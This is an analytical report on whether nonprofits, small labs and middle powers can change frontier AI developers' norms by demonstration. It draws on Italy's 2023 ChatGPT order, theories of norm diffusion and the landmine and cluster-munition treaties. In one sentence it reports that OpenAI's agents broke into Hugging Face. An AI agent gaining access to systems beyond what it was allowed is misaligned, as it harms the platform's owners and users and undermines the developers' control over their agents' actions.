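# Can small actors shift frontier AI norms by demonstration rather than market power?

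## What would count as a small actor changing a norm?

Frontier AI norms are shared expectations about how companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems should behave, including what they test before a release, what they publish about a model's limits, whom they let check their work, and how they treat outsiders who report flaws. Only a handful of companies train such systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI policy writers call them frontier developers. Law covers more of their conduct each year, but much of it still rests on custom.

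Many of those who want to start a norm in frontier AI are small actors, meaning organisations or states that cannot impose costs on a frontier developer through sales, market access or spending. A small actor might be a nonprofit that tests models, a university group that proposes a template for documenting them, a small lab that publishes its training data, or an aid agency that sets conditions on the chatbots it uses. It might also be a middle power that opens a testing institute. A middle power is a state with diplomatic and technical capacity but far less AI industry than the United States or China. The question is whether small actors have changed what frontier developers do by showing that something can be done, measured or published.

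Small actors have far less money and staff than frontier labs. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to tax figures in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. At its 2026 rate, Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about four hours. METR has grown since, but only to about 35 staff, which Gyges (2026) compares with Anthropic's thousands in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Some outsiders have more money. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists a single gift of $22.7 million from October 2026 on its donations page, *Funders*, which would cover eleven hours of Anthropic's compute and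 infrastructure spending.

### Norms, practices and rules

A practice is something developers happen to do. A norm is something they think a company in their position ought to do, and a rule is something an authority can punish them for not doing. All three can look alike from the outside while everyone is doing the same thing, but they can be told apart when a developer stops.

Suppose a frontier developer releases a model without a system card, the published document that describes a deployed product, its tests and its safeguards. If nobody remarks on the omission, publishing system cards was only a practice. If journalists and the company's own researchers complain, and the company feels it has to explain itself, there was a norm. If a regulator issues a penalty notice, there was a rule. One often turns into another, which makes norms hard to measure. Once a legislature has written a norm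 into law, continued compliance is weak evidence that the norm still has any force of its own.

### Demonstration and market power

A demonstration changes what other people believe is feasible, affordable or expected, but leaves them free to ignore it. Examples include publishing a working test for a dangerous capability, or publishing an unflattering audit of one's own product and withstanding the embarrassment. Market power is the ability to change a company's conduct by granting or withholding customers, inputs or market access. A dominant chip supplier has it, and so does a regulator that can keep a product out of a country.

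Italy's treatment of ChatGPT in 2023 is a fairly clear case of market power and a useful contrast to what follows. On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT suffered a data breach. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to limit its processing of personal data for the service in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) summarises the decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government and immediately stop offering ChatGPT there (The Decoder, 2023).

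Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists the terms the authority set on 11 April for lifting the order, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to post a notice explaining how and why it processes personal data, and put it where people would read it before signing up. It had to cite consent or legitimate interest, rather than a contract with the user, as its legal ground for training on personal data. It had to give people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a way to correct or erase false statements about themselves and to object to the use of their data in training. It also had to ask new users their age.

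ChatGPT was back in Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order and 17 days after the terms. *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy's demands* (Paganini, 2023) reproduces the authority's account of OpenAI's changes, which match the terms almost line by line. OpenAI wrote the notice, chose legitimate interest as its legal basis, and added a birth date field to the sign-up page. It said that correcting false statements was technically impossible for now and offered to delete them, which the terms allowed.

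OpenAI seems to have done worse on a condition that fell due later. The Garante had also ordered it to run a public information campaign on radio, television, in newspapers and online by 15 May. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for violations that included failing to carry out that campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine on jurisdictional grounds. The Irish regulator had become the lead authority for OpenAI in February 2024, after the company set up an Irish subsidiary, and the Garante should have handed over the case. If the Garante was right about the campaign, OpenAI quickly met the conditions for restoring its service in Italy but neglected one that fell due after the service was back. This is roughly what one should expect of conduct that rests on market power, which lasts about as long as the leverage does.

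Italy hosts no frontier developer and for most purposes counts as a middle power, but it was not a small actor in this episode because it could close its market to ChatGPT and did. It was also not alone, since France and Spain had begun looking into ChatGPT under the same European privacy law.

### The Brussels effect

A regulator with a large enough market can change conduct well beyond its borders without persuading anyone. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012, after the European Union's record of setting standards that companies then follow worldwide. A company that cannot afford to leave the European market has to meet European rules there, and if running two versions of its product costs more than running one, it applies the stricter version everywhere. Foreign legislatures sometimes adopt similar rules, partly because companies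 that already bear the cost want their domestic rivals to bear it too. Much depends on how much it costs to offer different versions in different places. OpenAI limited some of its changes to ChatGPT by location. It addressed its new notice on training data to people "in Europe and elsewhere", gave everyone in Europe the right to opt out of training, and showed its welcome-back page, with a button for confirming one's age, only to Italians. Posting a notice for all countries costs about the same as posting it for one, but extending an enforceable right to withdraw data costs more, and OpenAI gave that right only where the law required it.

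A small actor has none of this machinery, but its idea may still reach someone who has it. This is a large part of why credit is so hard to assign.

### Testing for influence

Four questions help to decide whether a demonstration changed what a developer does:

1. Did the change follow the demonstration, and soon enough for a link to be plausible?
2. Does it copy particular features of the demonstration, such as its headings, thresholds or vocabulary?
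3. Do the developers, or their documents, credit it?
4. Would it have happened anyway?

The Italian episode is a useful test of these criteria, even though the cause there was an order rather than a demonstration. OpenAI made two sets of privacy changes in the same week, and the criteria give different results for each. On 25 April it gave users a switch to turn off "Chat History & Training". Three days later it added the notice, the opt-out forms and the birth-date field. Both sets followed the order within a month, so timing does not distinguish them.

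The later batch meets every criterion. It copies the authority's terms, including the choice of legal grounds. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI publicly said it had met the conditions. It is also hard to think of a reason other than the authority's demands for showing an age button only to Italians.

It is less clear whether the order led to the switch. The switch lets people keep their conversations out of training, which is close to what the authority had asked for. But Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, denied that it arose from the ban and described a months-long effort to give users control of their data, according to The Star's *OpenAI rolls out 'incognito mode' on ChatGPT* (2023). She may well have been right, since a feature like that takes time to build. But she had a reason to say so either way, because few companies like to admit that a regulator influenced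 them. The order may have sped up the switch.

The strongest evidence that a small actor changed a norm is that others copied its unusual choices, since these rarely recur by coincidence. Public credit is weaker evidence than people usually assume, because small actors depend partly on a reputation for influence, and developers look more respectable when they thank a respected nonprofit. For example, METR describes an approach it once prototyped, in which developers scale their safeguards to measured capabilities, and adds that "many AI developers have since adopted policies built on this idea". METR benefits from this claim, so it needs checking, and Anthropic's 2023 safety policy is the obvious place to look for confirmation.

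The hardest question is whether the change would have happened anyway, since nobody can observe what would have happened if the small actor had stayed quiet. Researchers can instead check whether a developer planned the change before the demonstration, as Murati said OpenAI did. They can also check whether developers who faced the same pressures but weren't exposed to the demonstration made the change too.

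### How much of it they copied

Even a change that passes all four tests may not amount to much, so uptake needs grading as well. A developer can adopt a norm in form, by copying the document, label or procedure, or in substance, by changing the conduct it was supposed to change. The first can easily happen without the second. The birth-date field that OpenAI added in April 2023 is an age check in form, but a child can get past it by entering a false date. The Garante knew this and had separately ordered OpenAI to put a real age-verification system in place by the end of September. Similarly, a developer can publish a system card with all the usual headings but leave out the test results that a reader would need.

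The remaining grade is persistence, which measures whether the developer keeps the change after attention has moved on, and especially once it becomes a burden. Delaying a launch to finish a safety test when a rival is about to release is much stronger evidence of persistence than running the test with months to spare. Scores on the three grades may differ, and averaging them would hide important differences.

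### Rival explanations

The first explanation to rule out is the threat of legislation, because companies often adopt a standard voluntarily when they expect a legislature to impose a worse one otherwise. If adoption clusters around a bill's progress rather than the publication of the small actor's work, the bill is the more likely cause. The two can be hard to separate because small actors help to write the law. METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under EU law, on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. If a frontier developer adopts a METR method because the EU requires it, METR will have had real influence, but through the EU's market power.

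Customer demand is a less visible influence. A bank that buys access to a model may want written evidence that somebody has tested it, and a developer may produce that evidence to satisfy the bank. One sign of this would be a document that is more useful to a purchasing department than to a researcher.

Competition differs from the other rival explanations because it can take over after a norm has started to spread. If one developer copies a nonprofit, and the others then copy that developer to avoid looking careless, the nonprofit can claim credit for the first adoption but much less for the rest.

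Because staff move between organisations, the small actor may never really have been an outsider. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He concludes that METR was never meaningfully independent. METR's rules partly address this: it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. For norms, independence matters less than where an idea started. If staff at a nonprofit and a lab talk every week, the lab may have held the idea before the nonprofit published it, and the publication would then record a change already under way.

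Funding may tie small actors even more closely to AI companies. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder, supports much of the outside scrutiny of AI, including Epoch AI and the safety group Redwood Research, which received a $36 million grant. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Small actors' budgets therefore increasingly depend on how well the companies they study do, though none of this shows that a funder has softened anyone's findings.

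Finally, several actors may react to the same event. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, the company brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. A public breach gives a company reasons to invite outsiders, whatever they have demonstrated beforehand. Redwood's earlier work may have made it a natural choice, but crediting it with a new norm of openness would require first accounting for the effect of the breach.

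### Small at what date?

Some of the best-known examples come from organisations that are no longer small. OpenAI told the Rome court that it began research in 2015 as a nonprofit and has worked since 2019 through a capped-profit company in order to raise money. It made this change during one of the relevant episodes, the release of its text generator GPT-2. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, shortly before it unveiled the capped-profit company, and released the full model that November, by which time Microsoft had agreed to invest a billion dollars. OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019, but four years later it had one that Italy banned.

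Anthropic grew faster. When it published its first safety policy, in September 2023, it had been selling access to its Claude models for about six months. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) cites the company's prospectus for revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times the figure for the same months of 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the money the company has raised at $141 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Even in 2023 it was doubtful that Anthropic counted as a small actor, since it already competed with OpenAI for customers and researchers. By 2026 it could influence its rivals through market power alone.

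To credit a small actor with changing a norm, we need to know when it demonstrated the practice and when others adopted it. If rivals copied a lab while it was still small, its example is a reasonable explanation, but if they waited until it was taking their customers, competition explains the change at least as well.

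## What do theories of norm diffusion predict?

Most theories of how norms spread come from studies of states, companies, crowds and laboratory volunteers. Under all of these theories, a small actor can start a norm. They differ on what must happen next for it to spread, so they make different predictions about frontier AI.

### The life cycle of a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a norm into three stages. During emergence, norm entrepreneurs, who promote a norm before most others accept it, try to persuade a critical mass of states. Many norms never reach this tipping point. When one does, a cascade begins, in which adoption speeds up because others have already adopted. In the last stage, internalisation, states follow the norm so automatically that hardly anyone discusses it, just as few people now debate whether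 women should vote.

Different motives drive each stage. Norm entrepreneurs tend to act out of empathy, altruism or belief in the idea, and since they can rarely coerce powerful states, they have to persuade them. States that join during the cascade care more about looking legitimate, belonging and being thought well of. Earlier adopters use praise and ridicule, and sometimes material rewards and penalties, to bring them in. Later, habit and professional training take over. The fifth AI developer to adopt a practice may therefore have quite different reasons from the first, so a single explanation may not cover the whole industry.

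Finnemore and Sikkink's main example, women's suffrage, is encouraging for small actors. Twenty states gave women the vote between 1848, when American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, and 1930. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries adopted it without such pressure. The first were New Zealand, Australia and Finland, none of which could have imposed its choice on others. Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later.

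Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of states have adopted them, which fits women's suffrage in 1930 and the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. But every norm that becomes universal has to pass one third on the way, so faster adoption afterwards doesn't show that one third was the trigger. Finnemore and Sikkink call the hypothesis tentative, and acknowledge that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and can't predict where they will. With five or six frontier developers, a third is two companies, and it would be rash to expect the others to follow whenever two agree.

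Their other hypothesis, about which states must adopt a norm, is more useful here. A critical state is one whose refusal would compromise the norm's purpose, or one with unusual moral stature. The first criterion applies fairly easily to companies, but which companies are critical depends on what the norm is for. If the aim is to prevent anyone from releasing a model that could help build a biological weapon, every developer able to train such a model is critical, because one refusal is enough to defeat it. A norm meant to tell customers more about the products they buy is still worth having if only half the companies follow it, because each adoption does some good.

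Finnemore and Sikkink also collect hypotheses about which norms spread. Clear and specific norms should spread more easily than vague ones, and so should norms that fit what people already accept. A small actor has some control over both because it can write a precise template and present it as an extension of something familiar. It has much less control over prominence, the tendency of states to copy those they regard as successful. However, states that are insecure about their reputation should adopt new norms most eagerly. If companies behave the same way, a nonprofit's first convert is likely to be a developer with a reputation to build or repair, rather than the market leader.

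### Why organisations copy each other

The life cycle gives the order of events but doesn't explain well why one company would copy another. *The iron cage revisited*, by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (2000, first published 1983), describes three processes that make organisations in the same field grow alike, even while their managers try to change them. Coercive pressure comes from the state and from others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when managers who don't know what works copy organisations that seem to be doing well. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people with the same training bring the same idea of good practice to every employer.

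DiMaggio and Powell expect organisations to copy each other more when goals are ambiguous, technology is uncertain and staff are highly professionalised. All three conditions hold in frontier AI. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model is safe enough, and researchers move between a few employers, meet at the same conferences and read the same papers. Developers' safety practices should therefore come to look alike fairly quickly. But this kind of copying doesn't require evidence that the practice works. A company may imitate a rival's safety document to look responsible, which gives it no reason to adopt the practices the document describes.

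Political scientists who study how policies spread between countries use a similar but finer classification. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) distinguishes coercion, competition, learning and social construction. The last is usually called emulation, the name used in the earlier *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett). In all four, one government's choice depends on what others have done, which is how scholars usually define diffusion, according to Gilardi's *Transnational diffusion*. So it isn't diffusion when two companies independently invent the same test because both face the same threat.

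Small actors by definition cannot coerce others themselves. They can use coercion only by persuading a legislature or regulator to require what they recommend, as METR may do through its advice to the European AI Office.

Governments sometimes adopt a policy because they fear losing investment or exports to a country that already has it. A developer might similarly fear losing customers or researchers to a rival with a better safety record. A small actor such as a nonprofit cannot create this competitive pressure at the start, because it has no customers to win over. But once one developer has adopted a practice, competition can spread it to the others without further action by the nonprofit.

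Demonstration works most directly through learning. A government or company sees what happened when somebody else tried something and revises its view of what would happen if it did the same. The demonstrator's wealth doesn't matter, provided that the results are credible and apply to the learner's situation.

In emulation, a company adopts a practice because it has come to believe that a proper company does so. It forms this belief either because organisations it considers its peers follow the practice or because experts recommend it. A small actor can therefore spread a practice through emulation only if developers regard it as a peer or an authority.

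Each channel predicts a different pattern of adoption. A company that has learned from a demonstration should copy the parts that work, and stop if the results disappoint. One that emulates will probably copy the headings and vocabulary too, including features that don't help it. A company responding to competition should adopt a practice soon after a rival does and emphasize whatever customers can see. One acting under coercion has reason to limit the change to places where the law requires it, as OpenAI did when it showed its age button only to users in Italy.

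In their concluding chapter to a volume on the spread of liberal economic policies, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons find strong support for competition and emulation. They are sceptical about learning, at least in its textbook form, because it demands more information and better inference than governments can manage. This weakens the case for changing norms by demonstration alone, but governments learn under poor conditions. A privatisation may take years to show results, by which time much else in the economy has changed, whereas an AI developer can rerun a published test on its own model and see what happens. Learning should therefore work better for narrow technical practices than for broad commitments that can't be tested this way, such as a promise to halt training if a model becomes too dangerous.

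### Thresholds

Learning and emulation both depend on how many others have already acted. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this for decisions with two options, such as whether or not to join a strike or a riot. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits the person sees in acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out a good reason to wait: acting first often has significant drawbacks, even when everyone has reasons to want the change.

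The mathematics is short. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share that has acted by time t. The share acting in the next period is then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when it reaches a value of r for which F(r) = r.

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. One will riot even if nobody else does, one will riot if a single other person does, one if two others do, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the next joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If someone who needs two others to riot first replaces the person who needs only one, the crowd is almost identical, but the riot stops at one person. A newspaper would probably report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, and it would be wrong about the crowd both times. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models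 Revised*, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from people's average interest in acting to how that interest is distributed.

Suppose five AI companies, A to E, are considering the same safety test. A will adopt it once one other organisation has, B once two others have, and so on up to E, which needs five. Left to themselves, none of them adopts it. Then a nonprofit lab runs the test on its own model and publishes the results. If the companies count the lab as a peer, A adopts the test. That makes two adopters, which is enough for B, and each new adoption brings in the next company until all five have adopted. If the companies ignore the lab because they don't think its choices have any bearing on how a company should behave, none of them adopts the test.

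The lab persuaded only A directly, but without it none of the five would have adopted. If B's threshold had been three instead of two, the same demonstration would have converted only A. If every company's threshold had been one lower, all five would have adopted without the lab, starting with A. An observer who saw the lab publish and the companies follow could not tell that case from the original one without knowing the thresholds, so evidence about a developer's earlier plans is valuable.

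In Granovetter's model, people can give some members of a crowd more weight than others. Suppose a man will join a riot once 50% of the crowd has. In a crowd of 100, 48 people have rioted, so he would normally hold back. But 15 of his 20 friends in the crowd are among the rioters, and he gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger. He therefore perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins them. The same weighting can reduce the influence of outsiders. If the five companies give a nonprofit half the weight of a company, one nonprofit is not enough to meet A's threshold, but two are, and the other companies follow as before. This may be a reason for small actors to adopt a practice jointly even when one of them could demonstrate it alone.

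Luck matters a good deal in these models. Granovetter imagines drawing random crowds of 100 from a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99%. Everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly, but slightly more than half of the random crowds produce one rioter or none. In another calculation, he keeps the average threshold at 25% and gradually increases how much thresholds vary. The final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 after a tiny further increase. With only five companies, a new chief executive at one of them might be enough for a demonstration that failed one year to succeed the next.

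Nobody leaves the riot in Granovetter's basic model, though he mentions that departures could set off a "reverse bandwagon". Suppose that the five companies apply the same thresholds to staying as to joining, and that A's new management drops the test. E now sees four other adopters instead of five, so it drops the test too. D then sees only three and leaves, followed by C, which sees two, and B, which sees one, so the lab is alone again. If the lab closes instead, all five companies leave, starting with E and ending with A.

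Real companies may be less likely to abandon a norm than the model implies. Once a company has hired people to run a test and told its customers about it, stopping may be harder than continuing, and a law may forbid it to stop. In the model, internalisation makes a company's threshold for staying lower than its threshold for joining. Without that difference, a norm that every company follows may collapse after a single departure.

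### The committed minority

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a minority without special power or wealth can overturn an established convention. They recruited 194 volunteers and put them in ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, the software paired participants at random and showed them a picture of a face, and both typed a name for it. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), each gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Participants saw what their partner had typed but didn't know who the partner was.

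Every group soon settled on one name. Then the researchers' confederates, who had been among the participants, all began typing a different name and never switched back. The researchers varied the confederates' share of each group from above 15% to below 35%. They ran the groups in five pairs. In each pair, confederates made up less than a quarter of one group and at least a quarter of the other.

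The five smaller minorities, which made up at most 21% of their groups, all failed. By the last round, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name. The five larger minorities, which made up at least 25% of their groups, all won over a majority of the others. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

Before the experiment, estimates of how large the minority must be had ranged from 10%, in some simulations, to around 40%, in some studies of women in politics. Centola and colleagues' own model, in which people choose the name they have met most often in their last twelve or so interactions, gives about 24% for large populations. If people remember their last hundred interactions instead, the minority has to reach about 40%. In a simulation where participants like the new convention twice as much as the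 old one, less than 10% is enough. Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a universal value.

The participants' incentives are a better reason than the exact percentage to doubt that the result carries over to frontier AI. Participants wanted to match their partners and didn't care which name won. A developer that adopts an expensive safeguard pays for it even if all its rivals adopt it too, and may lose business to them if they don't. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes a large laboratory experiment that comes closer to that problem. People's preferences shift gradually, so they have to weigh what they would gain by abandoning a norm against the pressure to conform.

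The confederates also had an advantage that small actors lack, because the other participants could not tell them apart from anyone else and had to match them to get paid. A frontier developer knows which organisations are nonprofits and can keep selling its models without agreeing with any of them. Five companies also differ from an anonymous crowd because they watch one another closely, negotiate, and may guess that a rival will abandon its commitment under pressure. One company out of five is 20% and two are 40%, so no minority can be exactly a quarter.

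The experiment supports the more modest claim that a large enough minority can overturn a convention if its members don't waver, even when they have no more power than anyone else. For a small actor, recruiting one or two developers who will stick to a practice is therefore more promising than repeating a demonstration to companies that have already ignored it.

### Demonstration as information

Granovetter takes people's preferences as given. Economists who study leadership ask how one person's example can change what others believe, and so what they choose to do. In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, Hermalin (1998) starts from the idea that people follow a leader voluntarily, though the leader often has reasons to mislead them. As *Leading the Ignorant* explains his model, the leader of a team knows more than the others about a project's returns and gains when they work harder.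 She would therefore like them to think every project is a good one, so they have little reason to take her word for it. But they can see how hard she works, and by working harder when the returns are high, she shows them that the project is worth their effort.

A nonprofit that only says a safeguard would do developers little harm has the same problem as a leader who only talks, because it would want them to adopt the safeguard however much it hurt them. A small lab that runs the safeguard on its own product, and accepts slower service or fewer users, is more credible. But Hermalin's leader and followers are on the same team, and all gain if the project succeeds. A frontier developer may suspect that a lab with a few thousand users can tolerate drawbacks that would ruin a company with a billion.

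Laboratory experiments generally support the idea that leading by example works, but their explanations differ. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, found that leading by example raised contributions and earnings when the leader had private information about the returns. The experiment in *Leadership in Teams* suggests that people follow an example more because they want to reciprocate the leader's effort than because of the information it conveys. If reciprocity is the main mechanism, a small lab's example should have less effect than in these experiments, since a frontier developer is unlikely to feel that it owes the lab anything. Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002), in *Leadership and Economic Theory*, criticize Hermalin's model for leaving out inspiration. That may be a serious omission for norm entrepreneurs, who often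 want to change what people value as well as what they know.

An invented example shows the difference between the two. A safeguard is worth 4 to a company, perhaps because it prevents accidents that would embarrass it. The company thinks the safeguard will cost 10 with probability 0.6, or 2 with probability 0.4. The expected cost is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8,

which is more than 4, so the company doesn't adopt it. Then a small lab proves that the cost is 2. The company now gains 2 by adopting, and it does. Nobody has threatened it or changed what it wants.

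If the safeguard is worth only 1 to the company, proof that it costs 2 won't change the company's decision not to adopt it. The proof confirms that the decision was right from the company's point of view.

In the first case, the company will adopt without perfect proof, as soon as it thinks the chance of the high cost is below 25%, because the expected cost is then below 4. But small-scale demonstrations can mislead. Suppose the lab's trial is sure to succeed if the safeguard is cheap at full scale, and has a 50% chance of succeeding if it is expensive. After a success, the company should still put the chance of the high cost at about 43% and the expected cost at about 5.4, so it won't adopt. For a success to persuade it, the trial must have had less than about a 22% chance of succeeding if the safeguard is expensive at full scale. A lab may therefore do better to repeat its trial on a larger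 model than to publicise the result more widely.

Before the trial, the company has a 0.4 chance of learning that it can gain 2, so the answer is worth only 0.8 to it, and it won't run a trial that costs more than that. A nonprofit might, because it also counts the benefit to everyone else. Probably the best economic argument for demonstrations by small actors is that they can pay for information that is valuable to society but not worth the price to any one company. The argument is weaker when developers have far better facilities than any nonprofit and could have run the trial for very little.

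Information and social pressure can also work together. Suppose the safeguard itself is worth 1 to the company, and refusing it would damage the company's reputation by another 2. Adopting is then worth 3, which is less than the expected cost of 6.8 but more than the proven cost of 2. Neither the demonstration nor the criticism would have been enough alone. Before the demonstration, the company could tell its critics, perhaps sincerely, that the safeguard was too expensive, but afterwards that reply is no longer credible.

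### Predictions for the cases

If demonstration works mainly by informing developers, it should have the most effect on those who already had some reason to adopt a practice but were unsure whether it was feasible or what it would cost. Cheap tests and documents should spread further than safeguards that delay a release or give up revenue. If a developer adopted such a safeguard soon after a demonstration, without pressure from a law, customers or a scandal, that would be strong evidence that small actors can do more than this account predicts.

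The first developer to adopt a small actor's practice will probably borrow more from the small actor than later adopters do. If competition or emulation among developers then spreads the practice, later documents should resemble the first developer's, including its departures from the original. If later adopters instead keep drawing on the small actor's text, the small actor has probably kept some authority of its own.

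Theories of norm diffusion predict that developers will respond more to work by people they regard as technical peers than to equally careful work by strangers. Social ties between small actors and developers will make this prediction hard to test.

The form of a practice should spread faster than its substance when outsiders can easily see that a document exists but can't easily check what it describes. The gap should be smaller for practices whose results others can reproduce.

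If developers follow a norm because they see others following it, the norm should collapse when an important developer abandons it, and the companies that adopted it most reluctantly should leave first. If one developer drops a practice and the others continue without a legal requirement, the norm has probably taken hold.

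## Did small states' weapons treaties change powers that never signed?

The best-documented attempts to set a norm without the most powerful actors are two weapons treaties. Coalitions of small states, middle powers and charities secured bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later, much as mines do. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and the members had no practical way to make them comply, so enforcement does not explain any change in how these powers used, made or sold the weapons.

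### Going around the consensus rule

In the mid-1990s, governments were negotiating limits on mines under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Every state had to agree, and the heaviest users of mines would accept only modest limits. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states and 24 observers at a separate conference in Ottawa. He invited governments to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban, and 122 countries did. By then Canada had destroyed its own stock of 92,551 mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

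Axworthy worked closely with campaigners. Six charities and human rights groups had begun a joint campaign for a ban in October 1992, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual report, *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Norway hosted the final negotiations, where a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and the other governments refused. As a result, the United States did not sign, but the text stayed simple. Members may never use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, and they cannot attach reservations.

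The cluster munitions treaty came about in the same way. When the UN talks stalled again in late 2006, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo, and 107 states adopted a text in Dublin in May 2008. Several governments had wanted to keep newer munitions whose bomblets are supposed to destroy themselves if they fail on impact. Tests had put the failure rate of one such bomblet, the M85, below 1%. In a demonstration of the kind this report considers, Norwegian military researchers and deminers studied the M85s that Israel had fired into southern Lebanon in 2006 and found that about 10% had not exploded. Britain, which owned M85s and had hoped to keep them, gave them up during the Dublin talks. But Britain was already taking part in the talks and had allies there to please, unlike Russia or China.

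### What the non-members did

Countries began halting exports of anti-personnel mines before the mine ban treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have started the "virtual end to transfers" that Human Rights Watch (2024) credited to the ban. The United States stopped exporting the mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty opened for signature, and Russia and Israel announced partial or temporary halts in 1994. The campaigners have a better claim to having started the change than the treaty does, since one of their six founding groups, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, had lobbied Congress for the American moratorium. The treaty may then have helped the moratorium last 32 years.

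More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. In 2025 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines listed 12 producers, all outside the treaty. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing or developing mines. The other eight were listed because they had not ruled out doing so in the future.

Mine use also fell, though not everywhere. The campaign's researchers counted eleven governments laying mines in the year after the treaty took effect in March 1999, and only two, Myanmar and Russia, in 2006 and early 2007. In the period to October 2025 they named four non-members, which were Myanmar, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the counting began, so the norm seems to have had no effect there. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025. Half of them were in Myanmar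 and Syria, according to figures in Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), and neither country belonged to the treaty that year.

Stockpiles are the weakest evidence that the treaties changed non-members. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and estimates of non-members' stockpiles have fallen from about 160 million in 1999 to fewer than 50 million. But most of that fall seems to come from China. Researchers once estimated that China had 110 million mines, and China later told them it had fewer than five million. It isn't clear how many of the missing mines China destroyed and how many never existed.

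Non-members changed less on cluster munitions. Five of them (Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine) used the weapons in the year to mid-2026, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), and there was evidence of production in nine countries. No treaty member is confirmed to have used them since 2008, and 42 members have destroyed their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions according to Mines Action Canada.

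### American policy and American conduct

American presidents have repeatedly changed the country's policy on mines. Bill Clinton said in 1998 that the United States would join the treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon found alternatives, and George W. Bush dropped that goal in 2004. Barack Obama ruled out using mines anywhere but the Korean Peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in June 2022.

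Biden's policy is some of the best evidence that the treaty influenced a government that rejected it. Outside Korea, the United States promised not to "assist, encourage, or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. Those verbs come from the treaty's first article, and a government indifferent to the ban would have had no reason to define its own policy by it.

Biden's promise lasted 29 months, until 20 November 2024, when his administration announced that it would send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a treaty member that had no right to accept them. A second shipment followed in December. CNA (2024), an American research organisation, had warned early that year that a president can undo a policy more easily than a treaty.

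The United States changed its policy on anti-personnel mines more than its conduct. Between the 1991 Gulf War and 2024, its only documented use of them was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. It stopped exporting them in October 1992 and did not resume until the shipments to Ukraine. Use stayed rare even under presidents who had reserved the right to lay mines. That may reflect a norm, but the United States also spent those years attacking weaker opponents from the air, and an army on the offensive has little use for minefields.

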